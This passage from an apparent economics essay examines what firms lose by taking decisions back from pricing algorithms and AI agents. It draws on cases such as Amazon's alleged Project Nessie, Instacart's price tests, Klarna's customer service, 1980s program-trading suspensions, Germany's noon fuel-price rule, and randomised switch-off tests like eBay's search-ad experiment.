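If giving up the software had put Zillow and Redfin at a serious disadvantage, Opendoor should have benefited from their departure. It may have gained some sellers, but it still lost about $2.7 billion in four years. Zillow had more website visitors and might have done better than Opendoor, but it would have had to do much better to make a profit. Zillow therefore probably saved money by leaving, which would make L, the profit lost by withdrawing, negative. These companies provide little evidence about premise 4, that the loss is larger than the firm can bear, because that premise concerns firms whose software makes money.

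### Project Nessie

Amazon switched off a pricing system that may have been very profitable. When Amazon sells a product itself, its software normally matches other online shops' prices. Some of those shops had software that followed Amazon's prices, and the US Federal Trade Commission alleges in a lawsuit filed in September 2023 that Amazon exploited this with an algorithm codenamed Project Nessie (FTC, 2023).

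According to the complaint, Nessie predicted whether the shop with the lowest price for a product would follow if Amazon charged more. Where this was likely enough, Amazon raised its price, and it kept the higher price if the other shop followed. Amazon considered raising prices worth the risk if other shops followed at least 20% of the time.

An example shows why such a low success rate could be enough. Suppose Amazon sells 100 toys a day at $20 each and buys them for $15, making a profit of $500 a day. It then raises the price to $22. While its rival still charges $20, Amazon sells only 40 toys a day and makes $280. If the rival follows, Amazon sells 90 and makes $630. If Amazon gives up after one day when the rival doesn't follow, each failed attempt costs it $220. A success that lasts a month brings in an extra $3,900, enough to cover 17 failures.

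The FTC cites Amazon's estimates that Nessie increased the company's profit by $334 million in 2018 and by more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. Amazon's operating profit in 2018 was $12.4 billion, so Nessie contributed less than 3% of it. Amazon could easily have absorbed the loss.

The FTC says Amazon turned its Nessie pricing algorithm on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. Amazon paused it during Prime Day and the holiday shopping season, when the media and shoppers were paying more attention. After the 2016 holidays, it ran Nessie on twice as many products as before to recover the profit it had missed. A firm that can catch up like this loses less from a pause than its length suggests, so the figures for a short pause are a poor guide to the cost of stopping for good.

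Amazon paused its Nessie pricing algorithm again in 2019. According to the FTC, it did so because regulators were examining its practices. The FTC also says that Doug Herrington, who ran Amazon's stores business, asked in January 2022 about turning on "our old friend Nessie", and that no technical obstacle prevents Amazon from doing so.

Amazon's spokesman gave GeekWire a different account, saying Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. He said it ran for a few years on some products but "didn't work as intended", so Amazon scrapped it. If the FTC is right, however, Amazon repeatedly gave up a profitable system while its rivals kept theirs.

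A court may settle this in 2027. Judge John Chun let the FTC's case go ahead in 2024 but dismissed a few claims that states had added, according to Fortune (2024). In March 2025, New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their state-law claims over the pricing project, Law360 reported. MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025) gives the trial date as 29 March 2027. The two sides have since argued over whether to keep that date, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. On 25 November 2026 they filed their answers to each other's last major pretrial requests, and the judge will decide the case without a jury, according to Rhodes's *Price Fixing* (2026).

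Even in the FTC's account, Amazon did not return any prices to people when it turned Nessie off. Its ordinary software kept matching other shops' prices. The $334 million is therefore an estimate of what Amazon lost by using one algorithm instead of two, and does not include the far larger cost of setting millions of prices by hand.

### Instacart's price tests

On 22 December 2025, Instacart, which delivers groceries from other companies' shops, ended a programme of price tests in which some customers saw different prices for the same product from the same shop at the same time. The tests helped retailers learn what customers would pay, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Instacart shuts down dynamic AI pricing experiments following scrutiny of its tests* (2025) reports that the tests used Eversight, AI software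 that Instacart had bought for $59 million in 2022.

Instacart ended its pricing tests because of public anger and the threat of regulation. Three campaign and consumer groups, including Groundwork Collaborative and Consumer Reports, had published a study of the price differences. Groundwork claims in *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) that the practice could cost a family up to $1,200 a year. Consumer Reports mentions a reported FTC investigation and a proposed federal law against some individual pricing. Instacart admitted that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers" and immediately barred retailers from running more.

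Instacart has not published how much it earned from the tests or lost by ending them. The loss was probably small, because only a few retailers had taken part. Instacart had paid the $59 million for Eversight three years earlier, so that was not a cost of stopping. The price suggests how much Instacart expected to earn from Eversight, and it is small for a company with annual revenue of more than $3 billion.

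The retailers also lost the tool, although they did not decide to end it. They set their own prices on Instacart, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*, and had been able to run the tests since 2023. Retailers that relied on the tests had no notice. They could still keep their existing prices or change them by other means, but they lost a way of learning about their customers.

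### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, partly reversed its automation of customer service, though this is not an economic decision like setting a price or making a trade. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, according to Fortune (2025). Klarna began hiring freelance agents so that customers could always speak to a person, but it kept using the AI system, which saved it money.

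Klarna restored human agents for customers who wanted them, while AI took on more of the customer service work overall. Many headlines called the return of human agents a retreat from AI. Siemiatkowski disagreed, and told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that Klarna was giving AI more of the work. Later figures support him. By November, the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025).

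Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later. Its revenue grew faster, by 26%, so this spending fell from about 5.9% of revenue to 5.5%. The new agents can't have been a large expense relative to revenue, although the figures do not separate their cost from other spending. Klarna (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was 27% higher than a year earlier and its adjusted operating profit had more than tripled to $91 million.

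Klarna also found a cheap way to rebuild some of its fallback capacity. A Forrester analyst quoted by CX Dive said that Klarna had laid off agents with valuable knowledge of the company. According to CX Dive, Klarna then recruited new agents from among its customers, who can work when they like, much as Uber drivers do. These recruits already know the service as users. A manufacturer would struggle to replace its purchasing staff this way, because few people outside the trade know how to negotiate purchases of parts such as bearings.

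### The cases side by side

| Case | Making money? | Central to the business? | Did rivals keep theirs? | Why the firm stopped | Cost of stopping | Return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | No | To revenue, not profit | Yes | Losses and risk | 2,000 jobs, some losses on agreed purchases | No |
| Redfin's home-buying, 2022 | No | No | Opendoor did | Risk, uncertain benefit | Part of a 13% staff cut | No |
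| Project Nessie, 2019 | Disputed | No | Yes | Scrutiny (FTC) or poor results (Amazon) | Perhaps $334 million a year | Several times before 2019 |
| Instacart's price tests, 2025 | Unknown | No | Unknown | Public anger, threat of regulation | Unpublished, probably small | None reported |
| Klarna's customer service, 2025 (partial) | Saving money | Yes | Unknown | Poor quality | At most a few million dollars a quarter | AI's workload kept growing |

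The table has no trading or purchasing cases. There seems to be no well-documented example from 2026 of a firm taking either kind of decision back from an AI agent, which is unsurprising because so few firms had handed such decisions over.

None of the five firms was ruined, and most lost little. These cases do not show that firms usually lose little by withdrawing, because firms choose when to stop and may do so when they have little to lose.

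### The selection problem

Suppose 100 hotels use pricing software, and each could survive a loss of up to €400,000 a year. The software makes wrong predictions about guests at 10 of the hotels, reducing profit by €50,000 a year at each. It adds €100,000 a year to profit at each of another 60 hotels, and €600,000 at each of the remaining 30.

If all 100 hotels dropped the software one at a time, each would lose an average of €235,000 a year, and 30 of them would fail. But only the 10 hotels that lose money drop it, and each gains €50,000 a year. A researcher who studied just these 10 would wrongly conclude that hotels generally gain from dropping the software. Economists call this selection bias, because the hotels studied differ from the others in the effect the researcher wants to measure.

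A scandal leads more hotels to give up the software, but the sample of hotels that quit is still biased. If customers learn about the software and each hotel that keeps it loses €150,000 a year in bookings, the 60 hotels that gain €100,000 from it will drop it too, but the 30 that gain €600,000 will keep it. Studying exits that follow public anger, such as Instacart's, therefore still leaves out the firms that would lose the most by quitting.

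Failures are also hard to count. Suppose a court orders one of those 30 hotels to stop using its software, and a year later the hotel closes, owing money to its bank. The local newspaper may well blame the debt. A researcher looking for firms ruined by withdrawal would then miss this hotel, and withdrawal would again look safer than it is. People can also make the opposite mistake and blame a lack of software for a collapse that had several causes, like that of People Express.

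Some withdrawals that cost a firm little also go unrecorded. If the owner of the kitchen shop got tired of the pricing software, stopped using it and accepted a lower profit, no newspaper would report it. Large companies with public failures are much easier to find. The 60 hotels that gain €100,000 a year could also afford to stop, but without a scandal they have no reason to, so they never appear in lists of exits.

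### Cases that avoid the problem

Selection bias matters less when a firm stops using a system for a reason unrelated to how much the system earns. The cyberattack on Marks and Spencer, for example, forced the retailer to stop using its stock software regardless of how well it could manage without it. The estimate from that case, about 3% of food sales, is therefore more informative than anything from Zillow.

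Coles left its price-sharing service to settle a regulator's lawsuit, not because the service was unprofitable. But it may have agreed to leave because it expected to lose less by leaving than the other four retailers would. If so, its small gain is poor evidence of how leaving would have affected them.

The retailers that used Instacart's price tests nearly avoid the problem, because Instacart made the decision to end the tests for them. Comparing the change in their profits after December 2025 with the change at similar retailers that had never run the tests would give a fair estimate of what the tests were worth. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

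The Nessie case avoids part of the problem if the FTC's account is right, because Amazon gave up a profitable system for fear of being noticed. But Amazon could still choose whether to stop, and it knew that Nessie provided only a small part of its profit. A retailer that made half its profit from such a system might have accepted the scrutiny and kept the system running. Klarna also decided for itself how much work to give back to people, and it returned only a little.

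Public pressure also led several Wall Street brokerages to suspend program trading in the 1980s, even though competitors could have taken the business they gave up.

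## Withdrawal by a whole market at once

When firms stop together, each keeps the customers it would have lost by stopping alone, but only while its rivals stick to the arrangement. The Wall Street suspensions relied on the firms' own promises, whereas Germany's limit on petrol price rises, which took effect in 2026, is legally binding.

### The program trading suspensions

Most of the controversy over program trading in the 1980s concerned index arbitrage. Investors could trade the shares in the S&P 500 index in New York or a future on the whole index in Chicago, and the two prices sometimes diverged. If a basket of the shares cost $9.95 million when the futures price implied a value of $10 million, a firm could make $50,000, less its costs, by simultaneously buying the shares and selling the future.

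After share prices crashed on 19 October 1987, many investors blamed this kind of trading. Shearson Lehman and E. F. Hutton, which were merging, stopped doing it with their own money in January 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial Practice Halted by 2 Brokerages*. Salomon Brothers refused to stop and said its clients had not asked it to. In May it stopped too, along with Morgan Stanley, Paine Webber, Kidder Peabody and Bear Stearns. The same paper's *5 Brokerages Suspend Own Program Trades* reported that almost no major Wall Street firm was still trading this way for its own account.

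The five firms could easily afford to stop. Salomon said the business brought in less than 0.2% of its revenue, and Morgan Stanley said about 0.5% for the first quarter. Perrin Long, an analyst, thought that stopping could cut the bigger players' pretax profit by as much as 10% to 20%, partly because their other profits had slumped. His estimate looks like an upper limit. Even if Salomon's arbitrage had cost nothing to run, losing it would have cut profit by 10% only if the whole firm's profit was 2% of revenue or less.

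All five called their suspensions temporary. Goldman Sachs and Paine Webber stayed out, but Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Kidder must have resumed at some point, because in October 1989, 17 months later, all three announced that they would stop trading for their own accounts. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Major Brokerages to Curb Program Trading Activity* listed them among the four largest users of index arbitrage that September, but the ranking included trades for clients. Merrill Lynch came seventh with 12.8 million shares, although it had given up arbitrage for its own account nearly two years earlier, as the Associated Press' *Merrill Lynch, Kidder Peabody Curb Program Trades* reported.

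It is less clear why the three firms resumed than why they had stopped. The most likely reason is profit, because when some firms held back, arbitrage became more profitable for the rest. In January 1988 Robert Gordon, whose firm did program trades for clients, told the Los Angeles Times that the decline in program trading had widened the gaps between futures and shares. Suppose ten firms each earn $10 million a year from these gaps. If nine of them stop, the gaps stay open longer, and the tenth might earn $30 million. Any of the nine could then break its promise and earn far more than the $10 million it had given up.

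The second round of suspensions had a more specific cause, pressure from a large client. On 13 October 1989 the Dow Jones index fell 190 points, and criticism of program trading revived. Kemper Financial Services, a large money manager in Chicago, told Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns, Kidder and a smaller firm, Oppenheimer, that it would stop using them as brokers while they did index arbitrage for their own accounts. Three of the four suspended the practice within days, and Kemper went back to them. Kidder did the same the next Monday. The firms' stockbrokers had also protested that wild price swings were driving customers away.

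Kemper's boycott meant that brokerages risked losing commissions if they continued arbitrage. If a brokerage earns $10 million from arbitrage and the clients angry about it pay $15 million in commissions, it does better to stop until those clients lose interest, and then start again. The boycott also depended on knowing which firms did the most program trading. The New York Stock Exchange's figures showed this, because since May 1988 it had required members to report their program trades within 48 hours.

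Even while firms kept their promises, those promises covered only part of the market. Four of the five firms that stopped program trading for their own accounts in May 1988 continued it for clients, mainly large pension funds, which by then may have accounted for more than half of such trading. Alan Greenberg, who ran Bear Stearns, called the distinction between the firms' own trades and their clients' a "subterfuge" and stopped both. In 1989 his firm stopped only the trades for its own account. Program trading of all kinds reached a record 13.8% of the exchange's volume that September.

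The episode shows how rivals behave after promising restraint, but not how well people can replace software. In *Program Trading in Context* (1991), Furbush, an economist who had studied the crash while working at the SEC, reports that people made the decisions on the trading floors he had visited, and computers mostly helped to route the orders. The firms gave up a profitable technique without handing any decisions back to people.

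### Rule 80A

The exchange also set its own limits, which applied to every member. In January 1988 it asked firms, on a trial basis, not to send program trades through its automated order system once the Dow had moved 75 points in a day. By May it was cutting off their access to the system after a 50-point move. In November 1989, The Christian Science Monitor's *Program Traders Defend Practice* described further steps, such as holding program trades for 15 minutes after a 30-point fall and for half an hour after a 75-point fall.

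The longest-lasting limit was the version of Rule 80A that took effect in the summer of 1990. Once the Dow had fallen 50 points from the previous day's close, index arbitrageurs could sell a share only if its last price change had been upwards. Once the Dow had risen 50 points, they could buy a share only if its last price change had been downwards. They could still trade, but could not sell as a share's price fell or buy as it rose.

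The 50-point trigger soon became outdated as the Dow rose. It was about 1.7% of the index in mid-1990 but only about 0.6% in 1998, when the rule applied on most trading days. The exchange changed the trigger to 2% in 1999 and abolished the rule in 2007.

Rule 80A lasted 17 years, while at least three of the five firms that promised restraint in May 1988 had gone back to index arbitrage within 17 months. The exchange could enforce the rule because the orders went through its own systems, and no member could gain by ignoring it. The rule also cost the firms little at first, since the Dow rarely moved the 50 points in a day that triggered it.

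The rule may not have helped investors. Furbush argues that it discouraged arbitrage just when the market most needed people willing to trade. He had found no systematic link between the amount of program trading in each five-minute period on the day of the 1987 crash and how far prices fell in that period. Prices fell twice as fast in the afternoon, after index arbitrage had tapered off. But heavy selling may have driven the arbitrageurs away, so the timing does not prove that more arbitrage would have slowed the fall.

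### Germany's noon rule

Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. Parliament passed the rule after the Iran war pushed up fuel prices. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026) applies to stations that set their own prices and to companies that set prices for the stations they supply, so a station's German competitors all face the same limit.

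The rule slows pricing software without banning it. A program may still set the noon price and cut it later, but if it finds at four in the afternoon that a competitor is charging more, it can't raise its own price to match until the next day. Stations used to change their prices 20 to 22 times a day on average and now change them 6 or 7 times, according to the *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), the German federal government's answer to questions from members of parliament.

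A manager could keep up with one rise and half a dozen cuts much more easily than with 20 changes in both directions. The rule has therefore probably reduced the disadvantage a single station would face if it gave up its software, but a competitor's program can still undercut the manager within minutes.

The first study of the rule, *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026), found that margins rose. The researchers, from the German economics institutes ZEW and DICE, used prices from about 15,000 stations for the two weeks before and after 1 April. They defined the margin as the pump price without taxes minus the wholesale price in the Amsterdam-Rotterdam-Antwerp trading region. They estimated how much each station's margin jumped on 1 April, after allowing for its earlier trend, the day of the week and holidays.

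Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. The increase reached about 8 cents in the first week and then settled slightly below 6. Diesel margins rose by an estimated 2 to 3 cents, but they varied so much that this could easily be chance. Brands with fewer than 50 stations raised their petrol margins by 6.5 to 7 cents, and those with 400 or more by about 0.8 cents less. Justus Haucap, one of the researchers, suggests in ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026) that the large chains raised their margins less because competition authorities watch them more closely.

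A limit on price rises can raise prices because it makes cuts harder to undo. Suppose a station thinks its wholesale cost might go up by 6 cents in the evening. Before the limit, it could wait and raise its price if that happened. Now it has a reason to charge more at noon to cover the risk, and to hesitate before cutting its price in the afternoon, because it could not reverse the cut until the next day. According to Jung and colleagues, Denter's *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) shows in theory that such a rule may slightly raise average prices. Austria has had a similar rule since 2011, and studies there have found no clear effect on the average price.

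The German estimate should be treated with caution because the rule applied to every station on the same day, leaving no unregulated stations for comparison. The two weeks after it took effect also included Easter and fell in the middle of an oil crisis. The German government's account is somewhat different. It reports that the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April, peaked again on 8 April and then fell to roughly its late-March level. For petrol, however, the gap between wholesale and crude oil prices rose in early April and stayed high.

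Both accounts could be right if German wholesale prices rose more than those in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp region. In that case refineries and wholesalers, which the noon rule does not cover, may have kept much of the extra money. This would help explain why just over two-thirds of the independent stations surveyed by their trade association wanted the rule abolished, as Express' *Wirkt preistreibend* (2026) reported in August. Stations keeping an extra 6 cents on every litre would have little reason to complain, although many independents also reported practical problems with the rule.

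Later assessments have also been unfavourable. The motoring club ADAC compared March with April and concluded that the rule had made fuel dearer, according to heise online's *ADAC* (2026), though the effects of the war complicate this comparison too. A two-month cut in fuel tax from 1 May makes a longer comparison harder still. By September, drivers knew the best time of day to fill up but had not seen the lower prices they had hoped for, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026). That month the state of Schleswig-Holstein brought the rule before the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, as dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reported. The government can suspend the rule if the Bundesrat agrees, and must evaluate it after a year.

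Most stations seem to obey the timing rule. In the first month, fewer than 3% of price changes broke it, and well over 90% of those violations fell between 11:30 and 12:30, according to the Bundesregierung. Mehr-Tanken, a price comparison service, excluded that hour and still found that 2,995 of 15,240 stations had raised prices at a forbidden time between 1 April and 11 May. Those stations did so about 17,000 times in total, or fewer than six times each on average in six weeks, so dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) made defiance sound more widespread than it was. If stations change prices 6 or 7 times a day, the 17,000 increases are less than 0.5% of all changes.

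The independent stations' association blames slow connections between tills, pumps and price boards for the late reports. UNITI, which represents fuel traders, complains that the government has not issued the detailed regulation that firms need to apply the rule safely. Stations already had to report every price to the Federal Cartel Office, so breaches are easy to find. The states are responsible for punishing breaches, and the federal government named no fines when members of parliament asked in the spring.

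### Rent-setting software

American authorities have restricted the data that rent-setting software may use. RealPage sells landlords software that recommends a rent for each flat. The US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it used competing landlords' private data to help them keep rents high. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competing landlords' private data when it recommends rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor would check that it complied. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

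New York and California have gone further in some respects. A New York law in force since December 2025 forbids landlords to set rents with software that pools several landlords' data to recommend rents or other terms. RealPage sued to block it, arguing that it violates free speech. A California law in force since January 2026 covers shared pricing algorithms in every industry, but mainly when firms use them as part of an agreement to restrain trade or when they pressure others to adopt the recommended price. A landlord in either state can still use software that relies on the landlord's own records, so these laws, too, let firms leave many decisions to machines.

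Landlords probably have more to lose from these limits than petrol stations have from the noon rule. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination through the software raised rents by about $25 a month per flat. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the figure at $70 in December 2024. If the lower estimate is right and the new limits end the coordination, a landlord with 1,000 flats would lose $300,000 a year. A landlord that gave up the software while its neighbours kept it might lose much less, since their rents would stay high.

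Landlords therefore have little reason to support the laws, although tenants would gain whatever landlords lost. Both estimates cover the period before the restrictions, so they do not measure whether rents fell afterwards. A simple before-and-after comparison of rents would also pick up changes in interest rates and the supply of new flats.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Most of the firms that compete on speed in share trading would gain if they all slowed down, and Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions to bring this about. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry out all the matching trades at a single price, instead of handling orders one at a time.

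Suppose the dealer is offering to sell a share at £10.01 when news raises its value to £10.05. In a batch auction, several traders would usually get their orders in before the deadline and have to outbid one another, which would push the price up towards £10.05. A trader who was 10 microseconds faster than the others would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the period. If the period lasted 100,000 microseconds, the chance of that would be about 1 in 10,000.

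Batch auctions would let firms stop paying for faster trading, but firms would still need computers. If auctions ran every tenth of a second, each would end before a human trader could react to the news. For people to compete, an exchange would need to wait at least several seconds between auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading, which most other exchanges already used.

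Speed bumps are a milder measure. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives its own computers time to update certain resting orders before a fast trader can exploit them. The delay is the same for everyone, so traders can still race one another to IEX. Other exchanges, including Eurex for some options, have delayed only orders that would trade against a quote, which gives dealers time to cancel the quote first. NYSE American copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

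Exchanges have had little reason to end the race themselves. Budish, Lee and Shim point out in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges earn a lot from selling fast connections and data to the firms that compete on speed. An exchange that introduced batch auctions might win business at first, but its rivals could copy the design, and the first exchange would then have less income from speed and no lasting advantage. A regulator could impose auctions on all exchanges at once, but none has done so.

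### What made restraint last

The firms in these cases gave up one technique, changed prices less often or lost some of their data, but most kept their software, and no whole market handed a decision back to people. The cases are therefore better evidence about whether competitors can keep to a shared limit than about what full joint withdrawal would cost them.

Enforcement mattered most. At least three brokerages broke their promises once the pressure eased, although most of the large firms had promised restraint and the profit at stake was modest. Rule 80A and the noon rule did not depend on goodwill, and in both cases somebody was already recording every trade or price. A rule against letting AI agents place purchase orders would be much harder to enforce, because an agent's order can look exactly like a human buyer's. An inspector would have to examine the firm's internal records, and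 a manager who approved 500 orders a day without reading them would still technically comply.

A limit also has to cover everyone who could take the business. The brokerages' clients kept doing program trades, and a trader who dislikes one exchange's speed bump can send the order to another. German drivers can go elsewhere only if they are near the border.

How much firms' gains from the limit matter is less clear. Even if all firms gain, the rule still needs enforcement because each may want to cheat, but the gains do affect whether firms fight the rule. RealPage went to court, and the independent petrol stations are campaigning to abolish the noon rule even though their margins rose the most, according to the ZEW and DICE figures. The noon rule was only eight months old in December 2026 and may not last long enough to count as a success.

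Even if every firm in a market withdraws together, the market can lose business to foreign competitors, just as a single firm can when it withdraws alone. Furbush warned in 1991 that limits on arbitrage would send trading elsewhere. He pointed out that the New York Stock Exchange handled only 47% of the shares traded in the United States in 1990, and that the American share of world share trading had fallen from about 75% to just under 25% since 1975. Nearly all of that decline came before Rule 80A, so the rule cannot have caused it, but the figures show that traders had many other places to trade.

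The manufacturer with the purchasing agent would lose €200,000 a year by going back to human buyers. If a European rule made all its competitors do the same, and their costs rose by a similar proportion, each firm could recover its loss by raising prices a little under 2%. If half its competitors were in Turkey and China and kept their agents, the manufacturer could not raise its prices that much without losing orders, and would have to bear much of the loss itself.

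## Measuring the cost by switching the system off, with a worked assessment

A firm can measure much of what withdrawal would cost without giving up its software. In a switch-off test, it returns a randomly chosen part of the business to people, leaves the rest to the software and compares the profits of the two parts. Choosing at random avoids the selection problem in past exits, because the firm can't pick the parts where it expects to lose least.

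### Running the test

Suppose a retailer has 200 similar stores and an AI agent sets all their prices. The retailer picks 40 stores at random and has people set the prices there for 13 weeks. To allow for differences between stores, it compares each store's profit with that store's profit in the same weeks of the previous year. If profit rises by an average of €6,000 in the stores that keep the agent and €2,000 in the stores priced by people, the agent is worth €4,000 a store over the 13 weeks. Over a year and 200 stores, that comes to €3.2 million.

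Some of the difference will be due to chance. If the change in a store's profit typically varies by €10,000 for reasons unrelated to pricing, the 95% confidence interval runs from €0.4 million to €6.0 million. With only 10 stores in the test, a result of €3.2 million would have an interval from –€1.9 million to €8.3 million, too wide to be much use. The larger test costs the retailer about €160,000 in lost profit, plus wages.

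A firm can divide its products instead of its stores. The fashion retailer Zalando did this, though to decide whether to adopt software rather than drop it. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 tests, each lasting 4 to 10 days, during sales campaigns in 12 European markets. A new algorithm set the discounts for half of the products, while managers continued to adjust an older algorithm's discounts for the other half. The new algorithm raised profit by about 6%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 11%.

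Going back to the old process would therefore cost Zalando between almost nothing and a tenth of its profit on these sales. The company would probably lose more if managers had no algorithm to start from, since it has around 600,000 products on sale at any time. Every customer saw the same price for a given product, which avoided the complaint that ended Instacart's tests.

A firm with a single shop can alternate between software and people in randomly chosen weeks, which researchers call a switchback test. Each period has to be long enough for the effects of the previous one to fade. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company where these effects last two hours, so the best design randomises again every two hours. If a shop's customers buy three weeks' coffee whenever it is cheap, the shop needs periods of about three weeks and gets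 only 17 in a year. Xiong and Chin (2024), in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, show that switching less often reduces the error from these lingering effects but makes the estimate less precise in other ways. Customers may also notice that prices alternate and wait for the lower one, which they would have no reason to do if the firm had withdrawn the software for good. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) analyses this problem.

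### Errors in the result

Customers can move between the two groups. Suppose a shop sells two similar kettles that cost it €20 each. At €30, it sells 100 of each a week and makes a profit of €2,000. A manager would charge €32 for both, sell 90 of each and make €2,160. But in the test the manager prices only one of them. At €32 it sells 70 and makes €840, while the other stays at €30, sells 125 and makes €1,250. The manager appears to lose the shop €410 a week, although her price would earn it an extra €160 if she priced both kettles.

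Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation and Interference*, prove that price tests can point in the wrong direction like this, and find that this could plausibly happen in Airbnb's markets. They also show how to correct the error for small price changes when the two groups are the same size. In the kettle example, combined profit gives the right answer, because it rises from €2,000 to €2,090. Roemheld and Rao (2024), in *Interference Produces False-Positive Pricing Experiments*, report data from Zalando suggesting that tests on individual products can exaggerate an effect by up to 100%. Zalando's 23 tests kept similar products in the same group to limit this, but some of the 6% may still come from customers switching between products. Stores in different towns are safer to compare, since few customers will drive to another town for a cheaper kettle.

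During a small, short test, rivals' software will respond to individual prices, but their managers are unlikely to change strategy just because 40 stores price differently for 13 weeks. If the retailer gave up its agent permanently, rivals might learn that it reacts slowly and undercut it on the products customers compare most. They might also raise their own prices, as the other petrol retailers did after Coles left the price-sharing service. The test therefore leaves out the reaction that matters most to the argument from competition, which can bias the result either way. Rivals can also distort a test by running their own at the same time, as *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) points out.

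Unpractised staff will do worse in the first weeks than they would after a year, so a short test overstates the lasting loss. The retailer could leave the first month out of the comparison and check whether the gap is still shrinking at the end of the test. A test can also understate the loss. If the retailer gives the work to its three best managers, or lets them look up the agent's prices in the other 160 stores, they will do better than a full pricing department working without the agent.

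Staff may also keep the hardest work out of the test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, ran an experiment in which software developers listed tasks and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR concluded that its results probably understated the benefit of AI. A retailer can prevent this by choosing at random from its full list of stores or products and allowing no exceptions.

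The timing of the switch-off matters too, because software may earn most of its value on a few busy days. Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when too few drivers are free, broke down across New York for 26 minutes early on New Year's Day 2015. Hall, Kendrick and Nosko report in *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* that fares fell from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate, the share of requests that ended in a ride fell steeply, and waits reached 8 minutes. They compare this with the period after a sold-out concert that March, when the software was working and waits averaged 2.6 minutes. Switching it off on a quiet Tuesday morning would probably have made little difference. Two of the three researchers worked for Uber. Nobody set fares by hand during the breakdown, so the case shows the effect of having no replacement at all.

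### eBay's search advertising

In 2012, eBay switched off part of its advertising on search engines and found that the ads were worth far less than the usual methods suggested. eBay had delegated the bidding for these ads to algorithms, which updated its bids on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations every day. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis ran the tests while working at eBay's research labs and describe them in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2014).

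The first test covered searches that included eBay's own name, such as "ebay shoes". eBay stopped paying for these ads on Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines but kept them on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results, because people who typed the company's name were going there anyway.

For other searches, such as "cell phone", eBay stopped its Google ads for 60 days in 68 of the 210 regions of the American market. The researchers chose candidate regions at random and then matched test and control regions on their past sales. The ads had added only 0.66% to sales, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Blake and colleagues estimated a return of –63%, or about 37 cents in revenue for each dollar spent on ads. They used public figures for eBay's revenue and ad spending because the real ones were confidential.

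The common method of comparing ad spending with sales across regions and days gave a return of 1,632%, or more than $17 for each dollar, even after adjusting for differences between regions and dates. This estimate was too high because eBay paid for each click, and many of the people who clicked were regular customers. If 100 people click an ad and buy something, but 95 of them would have bought it anyway, the ad caused five sales but gets credit for 100. The ads did bring in new customers and people who seldom used eBay, but eBay spent most of the money on clicks by frequent buyers.

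Other delegated spending can mislead a firm in the same way. Some of the savings a purchasing agent reports may be discounts any buyer would have got by asking. To find out, the manufacturer with 500 small suppliers could have a person email 100 of them, chosen at random, and compare the prices. Each use of AI needs its own test because results vary between tasks. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which covers several experiments in online retail, found that AI increased sales in some tasks but that AI-written titles for Google ads brought no measurable gain.

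eBay's figure does not transfer as easily as its method. When the car information site Edmunds.com ran a similar test on searches for its own name, it lost more than half of the traffic that the ads had brought, according to Goette, Coviello and Gneezy, in *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*. VoxEU's *An experiment to estimate the effectiveness of branded search ads* suggests that much of it went to competitors who had bid on the name "Edmunds". *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search* finds that rivals take 6% to 15% of a brand's search traffic when its ad disappears from the top position, compared with 1% to 2% when the ad is there, though few of those clicks lead to an immediate purchase.

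The tests also measured the value of the ads, not how much better the algorithms bid than people would have. eBay could stop advertising without replacing it, but a shop that switches off its pricing agent still needs someone to set prices.

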